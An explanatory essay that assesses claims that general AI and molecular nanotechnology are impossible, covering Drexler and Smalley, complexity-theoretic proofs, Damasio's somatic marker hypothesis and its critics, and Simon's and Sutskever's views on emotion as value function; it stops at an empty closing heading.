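# Arguments that general AI and molecular nanotechnology are impossible, and how they have held up

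## What is said to be impossible, and in what sense

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things in which machines would mechanically guide reactive molecules so that each one bonds where the designer intended. As of late 2026, nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system, and there is no general agreement that any AI system counts as general AI. Critics of each have said that it is impossible.

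The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is vague. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that line and object that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, similarly complains that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. This vagueness is especially a problem for anyone trying to prove AGI impossible, since a proof needs an exact statement of what cannot exist.

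Molecular manufacturing is more clearly associated with one person, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He called it "nanotechnology" in the 1980s but later renamed it because others had begun using that word for all sorts of work. Its central device would be the molecular assembler, a molecular machine that positions reactive molecules so that they bond where intended. Drexler restated the idea in a 2003 exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which appears in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

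People have doubted and defended the two technologies together largely because of Drexler's 1986 book *Engines Of Creation*. It warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines could each endanger humanity and all other life. Drexler also expected each technology to speed up the other. Automated design software would invent molecular machines, and molecular machines would one day trace the brain's wiring cell by cell, so that engineers could copy it without understanding thought. Later enthusiasts also linked the two. The physicist Richard Jones points out in *The slow road to digital matter* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil relied on nanotechnology to explain how superhuman machine intelligence would control the physical world.

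General AI and molecular nanotechnology are linked by the hopes and fears they raise, though, which is no reason to think them equally feasible. Drexler was confident about assemblers, but he wrote that genuine AI "will require new science", which put it "beyond firm projection".

### Three meanings of "impossible"

Sometimes the claim is that a law of nature forbids the thing. Early critics of molecular machines argued that heat, which keeps every atom in constant random motion, or quantum uncertainty, which blurs positions, would make any machine of molecular size unworkable. One working example from any source refutes such a claim. Freitas and Merkle, two advocates of assemblers, recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the argument lost ground once people pointed out that living cells run on molecular machines. Drexler had given the same answer in 1986, noting that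 in some cells the machinery that copies DNA makes less than one error in 100 billion operations despite the heat, because parts of it check and correct the copy.

A weaker claim is that no workable design exists, even if the laws of nature permit one. This was mostly Smalley's position in 2003. He accepted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want", and he thought very few reactions would work reliably. Drexler hadn't supplied a working strategy, which Smalley took as a silent admission that there was none. A complete working design would refute this claim, and experiments can weaken it by showing that more reactions work reliably. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies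 moved pairs of carbon atoms from molecules to chosen sites on a silicon surface. They got the intended structure in 84 to 97 percent of attempts, depending on the step. A month later, the company's *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) described removing silicon atoms as well. These results are the right kind of evidence against Smalley, but they are still far from a design for an assembler. A laboratory microscope did the positioning, and in the carbon experiments it ran at four degrees above absolute zero.

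The claim may also be that nobody can build the technology in a reasonable time. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij makes this claim about general AI. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, she says that some people consider it possible in principle, but "principle isn't enough to make it actually doable". Her remark rests on a mathematical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) conclude that building human-level cognition is computationally intractable. This means that the computing needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine would finish.

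The proof starts with the task of learning to act as people do. The learner gets samples of situations paired with what people do in them, and must find a program, under a set length, that picks a fitting behavior noticeably more often than chance. The proof then relates this task to a problem that complexity theorists already regard as intractable, which is to decide from sample questions and answers whether some short program gets every answer right or no short program does appreciably better than a coin flip. A fast method for the learning task would also solve this problem quickly, so if the problem is intractable, no such method exists.

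Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found the gap in the proof. The last step works only if the learner can cope with any pattern of data, but human behavior is more structured than that. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have a structure that random dots lack. If "image recognition" replaces "human-level AI", the mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would show that no program can learn to sort a standard set of photographs, which a neural network had learned to do by 2012. This seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved that general AI is within reach either.

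The wording of a claim can be a poor guide to its type. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call general AI "mathematically impossible", which sounds like a law, but their argument depends on the claim that people and their surroundings are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal odds. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning offers guarantees only when future data come from the same distribution as the training data, and that data about people and their surroundings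 never will, because these are not ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is narrower than the label, because it concerns only what modelers can obtain. They argue that nobody can get the equations and the starting state for something like 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are materialists, and they do not claim that the brain's workings would be uncomputable "once known". A learning system that stayed reliable while its surroundings kept changing in ways its training had not covered would be strong evidence against their claim. They also say that the human brain responds well to such unrepeatable surroundings without preparation, which is a difficulty for their argument because evolution produced that brain without equations. They answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run a mathematical model. But a machine that does the brain's job need not be a model of the brain, and it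 is not clear that they have ruled such a machine out.

The three claims differ in strength, and much of the confusion in both debates comes from mistaking one for another. A law that forbids a machine also rules out every design and timetable for it. But a missed deadline is no evidence of such a law, and showing that no law forbids the machine doesn't show when, or whether, anyone will build it. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, from an organization that Drexler co-founded, concedes that although the behavior of molecular machines can be calculated, timetables "can only be guessed at".

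### The existence proof and where it stops

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an actual example. For general AI, the example is the brain, which is made of ordinary matter and can reason. Drexler thought the only possible objection was that mind is a special substance that cannot be imitated, and he noted that brain researchers see no evidence of such a substance.

For molecular manufacturing the example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The cell copies a gene from DNA onto a strand of RNA. The ribosome moves along the strand and joins amino acids one by one, in the order the strand specifies, into a chain that folds into a protein. A different strand gives a different protein, so the ribosome is programmable. It never handles individual atoms, but it is still "atomically precise" as Freitas and Merkle use the term, because they apply it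 to the finished product and not the method. The ribosome also doesn't depend on anything unique to a living cell. Molecular biologists have separated ribosomes into more than fifty molecules, mixed these in a test tube and got working ribosomes back.

*Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, calls biology an "irrefutable proof of concept" for complex systems built up from individually placed molecules. That broad claim is hard to dispute, but Drexler's proposal goes further, and so does the usual case for general AI.

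The brain's existence does not show that silicon can do what a brain does. The usual argument that it can relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including the brain if it is such a system. As Landgrebe and Smith observe, the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and even if it is true, it helps only someone who already has the system's equations and starting state. The principle makes it look unlikely that a law of physics forbids such a machine, but it leaves open whether anyone can find a design for one.

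The ribosome does not show that stiff, dry machines can do what wet, flexible ones do. Drexler knew that his assemblers would differ from anything alive. "No cell, for example, makes diamond fiber," he wrote. He explained that evolution was stuck with proteins because life can't shut down to replace its basic machinery, even less than a factory can. Smalley took the same fact as a warning. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so cannot build silicon crystals, steel or anything that water would attack. Jones, in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, thought cell biology was Drexler's most compelling argument but that it counted against Drexler's own design, because cells use the jostling and stickiness that rigid machines would have to work against. He thought the rigid approach broke no physical law but was the least likely to succeed.

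### A few lengths and energies

Wet and dry machines differ partly in energy, and four quantities are enough to follow most of the later argument. One is length, measured here in nanometers, or billionths of a meter. Two carbon atoms joined by an ordinary single bond, as in diamond, sit about 0.15 nanometers apart. Cowie and colleagues moved their molecules toward the silicon surface in steps of 0.05 nanometers, a third of that distance.

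Energies here are in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The typical energy of thermal motion is kT, a constant times the temperature, which is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. Breaking a strong chemical bond takes several electronvolts. A carbon-carbon single bond, for example, takes about 3.6 electronvolts, or about 140 times kT at room temperature.

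The chance of thermal motion supplying an energy E falls exponentially with that ratio, roughly as e^(−E/kT). For the carbon bond, the chance is about one in 10⁶⁰. Even with some 10¹³ vibrations a second, heat alone would take far longer than the age of the universe to break it. For a weak attraction of 0.1 electronvolts, about four times kT, the chance is around one in fifty, so such attractions break and re-form constantly. A great many weak attractions hold a protein in its folded shape, which is why, in Drexler's phrase, protein machines "cook when heated". The stiff parts he proposed would hold together by strong bonds throughout, so they would not fall apart from heat at room temperature. Strong bonds do not guarantee that the parts would stay in position or slide past each other without sticking, since a part can bend and rattle a good deal without breaking any bonds.

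### Who has to prove what

Freitas and Merkle argue that one workable design is enough to show that something is feasible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. They grant that this can be done. Computer scientists have proved that no program, including any not yet written, can tell for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop. Freitas and Merkle complain that critics of assemblers used the word "impossible" without attempting such a proof.

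This is fair, but the asymmetry is not evidence for any particular design. There are endless untried designs for a perpetual motion machine, and their number is no reason to expect one of them to work. Someone who says that a desktop factory made of diamond-like parts will work is making a claim about one family of machines, and has to support it part by part. The ribosome cannot serve as the one workable design here, because it is a different kind of machine.

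In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes between the fact that nobody has ever seen a nanofactory and the claim that one would contradict known science. The lack of observations carries much less weight than a contradiction would. Anyone who says that a simulated molecular gear would behave differently in reality must either find a flaw in the simulation or propose new physics. Yudkowsky sympathizes with Drexler but acknowledges that nobody has calculated a whole nanofactory atom by atom, that the case for one rests on abstract reasoning that sometimes goes wrong, and that for now it is "merely a best guess". One reader objected below the essay that even this was generous, since trends that hold at one scale often run into some new limit at the next, and Drexler had no measured trends extending down to the scale of his complex motors.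 The objection is reasonable, but it is a request for measurements rather than an argument that the machines cannot exist.

Critics of general AI have the same burden. Someone who says that no machine could ever reason as people do has to name something, perhaps emotion, that reasoning requires and every possible machine would lack.

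## The claim that reasoning depends on emotion

In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser listed emotion among three features of human thought that he found missing from every computer program then running or planned. Simon (1967) quotes the passage in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. Neisser wrote that human thinking always belongs to a cumulative process of growth and development, that it begins "in an intimate association with emotions and feelings which is never entirely lost", and that almost everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once. He concluded that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought.

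A program of that time pursued one goal, and every step served that goal. A person giving a talk wants to inform the audience but, in Simon's example, may also want to please them, impress them or earn their love, and responds to the faces in the room. Something has to determine which of these competing motives gets attention, and in people feelings seem to play a large part in that choice.

Neisser's observation describes people and the programs of 1963, but it doesn't show what later programs could not do. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, accepted the description and sketched how a program could have emotions and several motives. The observation is an obstacle to AI only if reasoning fails without emotion. One way to test this is to study people who have lost some of their emotions but kept their intelligence. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought he had found such people.

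### Elliot and the somatic marker

Elliot, one of Damasio's patients, had a family and a successful business career until he developed a brain tumor. The tumor and the surgery to remove it damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. He still did well on intelligence tests, and the psychologist Abigail Marsh writes in Edge's *Caring Machines* (2015) that he kept abilities including long-term memory, vocabulary, and mathematical and spatial reasoning. But the philosopher Aaron Sloman recounts in *Damasio's Error* that Elliot became impulsive, kept at trivial tasks while important ones waited, and could no longer hold a steady job. He also lost his business sense, his money, and his wife and family. Marsh adds that he struggled to decide what to eat for lunch or which color of pen to write the date with.

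Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes a group of patients who had lost their good judgment, although their knowledge, language, attention, working memory and logic all tested as normal. They had also lost the ability to express and feel emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio could find nothing else wrong with them, so he reasoned that the emotional loss was helping to cause their bad decisions.

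His explanation is the somatic marker, a bodily signal learned from past outcomes that steers a person toward or away from an option. Suppose someone lends money to a charming acquaintance and never gets it back. The loss causes a bodily reaction, perhaps a sinking stomach and a racing pulse, and the ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that reaction. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the relevant facts come to mind. At nearly the same moment, the stored link sets off the old reaction through structures such as the amygdala, which can trigger changes in the gut, blood vessels and glands. The brain registers the unpleasant bodily state alongside the thought of lending, and this marks lending as a bad option. The person can reject it at once or examine it more closely, and then apply ordinary reasoning to the options that remain.

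Damasio added that a marker can work without a change in the body or a conscious feeling. In what he called the "as if" loop, the brain's body-sensing areas adopt the pattern directly, as though the body had changed, and he suspected that people use this shortcut more often than the body itself. A marker can also bias a decision without the person noticing, and Damasio thought that a number of daily decisions "undoubtedly proceed without feelings".

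In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, Damasio argues that people need markers to make decisions. *Antonio Damasio on Emotion and Reason*, by the executive coach Ed Batista, quotes the argument at length. Someone using logic alone would have to imagine each option's consequences at several points in the future, measure unlike gains and losses on a common scale, and keep all the results in mind to compare them. At best this would take far too long, and at worst the person would get lost and never decide. In his account, markers remove many of the options before the analysis begins.

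Part of this argument depends on the small capacity of human attention and working memory, which a computer need not share. But possible outcomes multiply so fast with each step into the future that any reasoner, however large its memory, will often need a way to discard most of them without examining them.

### Whether wanting has to be felt

Marsh, writing for Edge, used Elliot's case to draw a conclusion about machines. Her argument has roughly this form:

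1. To make a decision, one has to want one outcome more than another.
2. Wanting is an emotion, something one feels.
3. A machine that can only think feels nothing.
4. So such a machine wants nothing and decides nothing. It may solve problems, but it will stay passive before any choice.

Marsh supports the second step with everyday choices. No formula settles whether an apple is better than an orange, so people choose by a vague sense of wanting one more, and Elliot had lost that sense. She compares him to people with severe depression who spend days in bed because they expect no pleasure from anything. She thinks an unfeeling machine would likewise be "forever bedbound". She considers a feeling machine unlikely "anytime soon" because neuroscientists are so far from understanding how feeling arises, but she does not call one impossible.

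The claim that reasoning depends on emotion has three versions that are easy to confuse. The weak version is that human reasoning uses emotion, which implies nothing about machines. The middle version is that any good reasoner, human or not, needs something that does emotion's job of ranking outcomes, directing attention and prompting action. That only gives designers of machines a requirement to meet. The strong version is that whatever does this job must be felt. Marsh needs the strong version, because only that would rule out a machine that decides without feeling.

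Her evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. "Wanting" can mean ranking outcomes in a way that leads to action, or having a feeling. Her first step is plausible if wanting means ranking, but her second is plausible only if it means feeling. Damasio's account separates the two, since his markers can influence a choice without anyone feeling them.

Elliot's case is also a poor example of passivity. He made many decisions after his surgery, and they ruined him. Damasio expected people without markers to decide slowly and with more errors, or at random and on impulse. Elliot's trouble deciding about lunch and pens comes close to the paralysis Marsh describes, but most of his story doesn't.

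The strong claim still has defenders. Diaz-Leiva (2026), in *Human Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can simulate a preference but cannot decide from a genuine one, because that would require it to experience its own fragility. This ties preference to a vulnerable living body, as Damasio's later work also tends to do. It may be a reasonable account of what makes a preference genuine, but an argument against general AI would have to show that a machine with only simulated preferences would make worse choices, and this one does not.

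### The Iowa Gambling Task

The patients' trouble was obvious in daily life, but for years no laboratory test could detect it. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised one at the University of Iowa and described it in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards that look alike. The player turns over one card at a time, from any deck, and tries to make as much money as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning the card. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance.

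| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties | Penalties over ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | frequent, smaller | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | rare, larger | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | frequent, smaller | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | rare, larger | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D, but players lose an average of $25 a card on A and B and gain $25 a card on C and D. Players can't calculate these averages exactly during the game, so they have to estimate roughly which decks are risky. Even a group with superior memory and IQ, who were asked to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, could not give the net figures.

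The study mainly compared 44 healthy people with E.V.R., apparently the same man as Elliot, and six other patients with similar damage. Healthy players tried all four decks, favored A and B for a while, and by about halfway had settled on C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the difference. E.V.R. played again after a month, once more the next day, and a fourth time six months later. He did no better, although healthy players who repeated the game improved.

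Greed for the $100 did not seem to explain this either, because in a variant with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the patients gave more weight to the penalties. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

To look for the markers, the group measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Damasio reports that healthy players began to show strong responses in the four seconds or so before they chose from a bad deck, and that these responses grew as the game went on. They showed no comparable response before choosing from a good deck. The patients showed no such responses before choosing from either kind of deck, although their skin reacted normally after they lost money. In a separate test, they also reacted normally to loud noises, but not to pictures of mutilation or social catastrophe. The patients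 still had some emotion, so their results can't show how someone with none would decide.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, interrupted the game at intervals to ask players what they knew about it. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) later summarized the results. Healthy players had a hunch about the decks from around the 50th card, on average, and a clear understanding from around the 80th, but their warning responses and their preference for the good decks began before the hunch. Some healthy players chose well without ever reaching a clear understanding, while several patients reached one and still chose badly. The researchers drew their boldest conclusion from this, that unconscious biases guide people before knowledge does, and that knowledge without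 those biases may not be enough for them to choose well.

### The battery and the horn

Sloman reduces the argument from patients like Elliot to the claim that frontal lobe damage impairs both emotion and intelligence, so intelligence requires emotion. He thinks this inference is invalid. The same reasoning would prove that a car needs a working horn to start, because a damaged battery both silences the horn and keeps the car from starting. But a car with a broken horn still starts, since the horn and the starter motor only share a battery. The frontal lobes might likewise support emotion and intelligence without either needing the other.

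Sloman is right about the logic, and his objection also applies to Marsh's comparison with depression, since whatever takes away a depressed person's pleasure might separately take away the drive to get out of bed. The skin-conductance results help Damasio somewhat, because they show a bodily response just before the choice, when a marker ought to act. But that response need not cause the choice. Both could come from some earlier process, just as a dead battery both silences the horn and stops the engine from starting.

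Sloman acknowledges that an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, and he notes that Damasio offered further theory to support his conclusion. But Sloman also doubts the conclusion itself because, in his experience, people can learn to choose between conflicting motives calmly, even coldly, simply by having preferences or accepting principles. He argues that counting preferences and principles as emotions would make Damasio's claim trivial. Sloman's appeal to experience is weaker than his point about logic, because an unnoticed marker could influence a choice that feels calm.

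### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim that players make good choices before they know why. The Iowa group had asked players to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when answering such open questions, especially things they are still unsure of. So Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions during the game and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points. The questionnaire asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average gain or loss, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one from then on.

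Asking the original questions reproduced the original study's statistically significant results, but the questionnaire showed that most players could identify a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. Players tended to know the better decks more reliably than they chose them, and nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified their choice. Leaving aside one student who seemed to play at random, only one player chose well without such figures, and she could explain her preference in words.

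The comparison with the Iowa study is not quite direct, because the two studies defined a good deck differently. Maia and McClelland called a deck good if it had paid best in that player's own experience so far, which early in the game could mean A or B. The Iowa group counted only C and D as good. Maia and McClelland (2005) therefore reanalyzed their data by the Iowa standard and found that at least 80 percent of their players knew the good decks by the 50th card. Hunches began at about that point in the 1997 study, and they point out that the 1997 study had no statistically significant evidence of warning responses before then.

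This seems to remove the main reason for thinking that the body responds to good and bad choices before the player is aware of which is which. Maia and McClelland note that it does not prove that conscious knowledge produced the good choices. Players might have used the same memory both to choose and to answer questions, without either activity causing the other.

Maia and McClelland also questioned what the skin responses meant. In the original game, results from the bad decks were worse on average and also varied more. They describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that gave the good decks the larger swings instead. Players then showed stronger responses before choosing from the good decks, and still chose them more often. The response might therefore reflect how much a deck's results vary rather than how bad the deck is. Damasio's group replied that the responses in the changed game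 could be positive markers. But in that case a person can't know from sweating alone whether to go ahead or hold back, and as of 2004 the group had not found another bodily signal that distinguishes the two.

How much this matters depends on how much the hypothesis rests on the gambling task. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) write in a review that the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from the task. Bechara and colleagues had argued otherwise in 2005. They held that the main evidence was the patients' loss of emotional reactions, which they had observed before the task was invented. They added that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not what a player knows about the decks. They also asked why, if warning responses come from knowledge, the patients who knew which decks were bad showed none.

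Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer to that question. The damage might cut the routes from knowledge to both action and bodily reactions. As in Sloman's battery analogy, a single fault would then cause both failures. The patients' results fit this explanation about as well as they fit Damasio's theory.

### Unlearning a good deck

The order of the cards may explain why patients who know better still choose badly. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, which is $1,250. Anyone who tries it early learns to treat it as a good deck and later has to unlearn this. Psychologists call this adjustment reversal learning. In one experiment that Maia and McClelland describe, patients with damage low in the frontal lobes won points by touching one pattern on a screen and leaving another alone. The experimenters then reversed the rule. The patients could say that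 it had changed, but they didn't adjust their behavior. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later found the same kind of difficulty in patients whose damage was confined to the ventromedial area.

In 2005, Fellows and Farah published results from a shuffled version of the gambling task. Each deck held the same cards as before, but in a different order, so A and B no longer looked like the best decks at the start. Overall, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy players. This is probably the most damaging result for the somatic marker hypothesis. The shuffled game still requires people to choose under uncertainty from rewards and penalties, and if the hypothesis were right, people without markers should have found that hard too.

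The result also casts doubt on the idea that the patients ignore the future. Maia and McClelland observe that players incur any penalty as soon as they turn over the card. Even a player who cared only about the next card would therefore have reason to avoid a bad deck.

Bechara and colleagues replied first that dropping a habit requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Second, they noted that after a loss patients leave the bad deck, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. A mathematical model of their choices suggested that they follow the latest result and neglect the earlier ones. Patients who do this are not just repeating an old habit. Still, it's hard to see why they would do so well once someone had shuffled the cards. And if markers are needed only for dropping habits, they do much less than Damasio first proposed.

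A bad score in the game is not a reliable sign of lost emotion. Later studies found that people with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, an area important for working memory, also play badly. Bechara and colleagues agree that they do, and attribute it to causes other than lost emotion.

### Signals from the body

Sloman's example suggests a more direct test, breaking the horn and leaving the battery alone. For Damasio's theory, that would mean removing the signals from the body without damaging the ventromedial cortex. People whose brains receive little feedback from their bodies, for instance after an injury high in the spinal cord, come close to this condition. Damasio's case would be stronger if they chose badly, but if they chose well, he could answer that the "as if" loop had supplied the missing signal within the brain. This makes the theory hard to refute, but also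 less useful for arguing that reasoning needs a living body. If the brain can simulate the signal and get the same benefit, the body is not strictly necessary at the moment of choice.

Other evidence suggests that the signal need not pass through the body. Simon cites older work in which animals still displayed emotion normally after losing many of the connections between the central nervous system and the nerves that regulate the internal organs. That work concerns displaying emotion rather than making decisions, but Maia and McClelland cite evidence closer to decision-making. One part of the amygdala produces bodily reactions and another controls learned actions, and damage can disable either one while sparing the other. If bodily reactions guided those actions, losing the reactions should have disrupted the actions too.

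They also note that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions. Damage to the connected parts of the striatum causes the same trouble with reversal learning. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argued that sending a signal out through the body and back would be a noisy and inefficient way to choose an action when a direct route exists.

Maia and McClelland argue that other explanations, often simpler ones, can account for all the evidence offered for the somatic marker hypothesis, though they don't claim to have disproved it. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, the weak claim could still be true, since Damasio's markers are only one way in which emotion might affect decisions. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, call them a "putative account of the mechanism", while accepting that research on these patients suggests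 a key role for emotion in practical decisions. That role is not always helpful. Bechara and colleagues note that in certain tasks, patients with ventromedial damage make better decisions than healthy people do.

The critics' explanation also fits the middle claim rather well. Someone who stops choosing a deck once it turns bad must have kept track of the deck's value and changed their choices accordingly. A direct connection from the ventromedial cortex to the striatum could make this possible without a sinking stomach, and perhaps without any feeling at all. The patients who could name the bad decks but still chose them were not using that knowledge to guide their choices.

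## The reply that machines can do the work of emotion

Simon answered Neisser in 1967 by sketching a mind with several motives and something like emotions. He wanted to explain human behavior rather than what computers might achieve, but he described the parts of this mind as programs. If those programs do for a machine what emotions do for a person, a machine could have the benefits of emotion whether or not it felt anything.

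### Knowing when to stop

Simon assumed that the brain can do only a few things at a time. He estimated that in a tenth of a second it can work on about seven familiar items. Even if many processes ran side by side, any that depended on each other would need a coordinator, which would have to take things in order.

The obvious way to run such a mind is to break each goal into smaller ones. To walk to a certain address, a person walks the length of a block, crosses the intersection, and repeats this until the number is right. Every step then serves the main goal, which is the single-mindedness that Neisser complained about. The mind also needs to know when to give up on a goal or call it finished, and Simon listed four rules for this:

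- Achievement: the goal is complete, as when a mathematician finds the proof.
- Good enough: the result passes a set standard, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn. Simon's word for this was "satisficing".
- Impatience: the time has run out, so the person takes the best option found so far.
- Discouragement: the person has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed.

Impatience and discouragement are names of feelings, but a program can follow these rules with a clock and a counter.

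Simon then answered Neisser's point about multiple motives by showing how such a mind could serve them without emotion. Goals can wait in a queue or take turns, and one goal can have many conditions attached. A hungry gentleman, for example, wants roast beef that he has paid for, and he wants to eat it with a knife and fork in his dinner jacket. Chess programs of the time already evaluated the safety of their pieces, control of the center and the opponent's freedom to move. Simon thought programs seemed single-minded mainly because programmers had given them very simple criteria.

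### The interrupt

Simon brought emotion into the design because some needs can't wait in a queue. Someone doing a crossword, for example, has to drop it if a dog attacks. Simon therefore added an interrupt, which requires some part of the system to keep watch almost continuously and to be able to set aside whatever else is going on.

He described three kinds of trigger: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs, and alarming associations from memory. Hunger, for example, could grow with the hours since the last meal and interrupt other activity once it passed a threshold. A program that simulated how people memorize syllables already had a simple interrupt that made it stop studying one syllable when the next appeared.

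In people, a sudden, intense event replaces the current goal with a new one, arouses the body, and produces a feeling. Simon's theory dealt with the change of goal and largely ignored the arousal and the feeling. He argued that this interruption has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion, and his theory accounts for several familiar facts. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, but with practice both the interruptions and the alarm become rarer. Other people are the least predictable part of most surroundings, which would explain why dealing with them stirs so much emotion, and why an experienced salesman finds it less stressful. A trigger that persists can keep interrupting the person's response to it, preventing an organized reaction. Simon conceded that the theory probably doesn't explain why music moves people.

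The theory also fits part of Elliot's story. He kept at trivial tasks while important ones waited, so he seems to have had trouble with stopping rules or interrupts. But an interrupt only draws attention to a problem and doesn't settle whether to run from the dog or stand still. Damasio's patients had no trouble paying attention and still chose the bad decks, so a good reasoner also needs some way to judge how promising each option is.

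Simon argued that emotion serves a function, but *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) traced it to interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, in which fulfilling or frustrating one motive can disturb processes that other motives have started. Sloman summarized the argument in *Emotions* (1990), a post to an online discussion group. An agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it can't predict, needs mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY are capable of generating emotional states". To feel those states, it would need further mechanisms for monitoring itself. If Sloman is right, emotion and good judgment go together in people because both come from the same design, and an engineer who copied that design would not need to add emotion separately.

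### Judging before the outcome

In machine learning, a value function V(s) is a learned estimate of the average final result to expect from a situation s. Suppose a chess player wins 60 percent of the time from a certain position, so its value is 0.6, and then makes a careless move that loses a knight and lowers the value to 0.3. The drop shows at once that the move was bad, even if the game lasts another forty moves.

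Such estimates greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible plans. If the planner uses a value function to discard eight of the ten options at every step, 2⁵ = 32 plans remain. This takes 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 310 quick estimates, after which the planner can examine the 32 plans carefully.

Damasio thought that somatic markers save people effort in much the same way. The shortcut is risky because a wrong estimate can eliminate the best plan early. If the best option has a 90 percent chance of surviving each cut, the best plan has only a 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, chance of surviving all five. A value function therefore has to be accurate as well as fast, but this calculation doesn't require it to involve feeling.

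### Sutskever on what models lack

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence, connected emotions with value functions in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed all his emotion. The man remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. He sounds like Elliot or a similar patient. If he was one of Damasio's patients, the story has been exaggerated, because those patients still had some emotion.

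Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that emotions should correspond to roughly that, but he saw no great analogy in machine learning, because value functions were not prominent in the methods of the time. In the usual method, a model might take thousands of steps to solve a problem. The training process then grades the solution and uses that one grade to adjust every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. With a value function, a model that abandoned an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately that trying it had been a mistake.

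Sutskever suspected that evolution had built emotions into the human value function. He thought they might serve people well in a world so unlike the one they evolved in because simple things are useful in a broad range of situations, and emotions are simple. They do sometimes mislead people, as hunger does, if it counts as an emotion, where food is abundant.

He did not think a machine strictly needs a value function. He said that anything a model can do with one, it can do without one, "just more slowly". That may be true of training, which he was discussing, but planning without a value function can be so much slower that it never finishes. With twenty steps instead of five, the planner above would have to consider 10²⁰ plans without a value function and about a million with one.

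Sutskever was more concerned that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but has a less successful career than a student who practices for 100 hours and has a feel for the subject. He said a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they can sense how well they are driving without a teacher grading them.

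AI systems have become much better since then, especially at mathematics, but Sutskever's complaint was about how much practice they need and how well their skills transfer. He also thought the gap could be closed, and took people's ability to learn this way as proof that "it can be done".

### The emotion vectors in Claude

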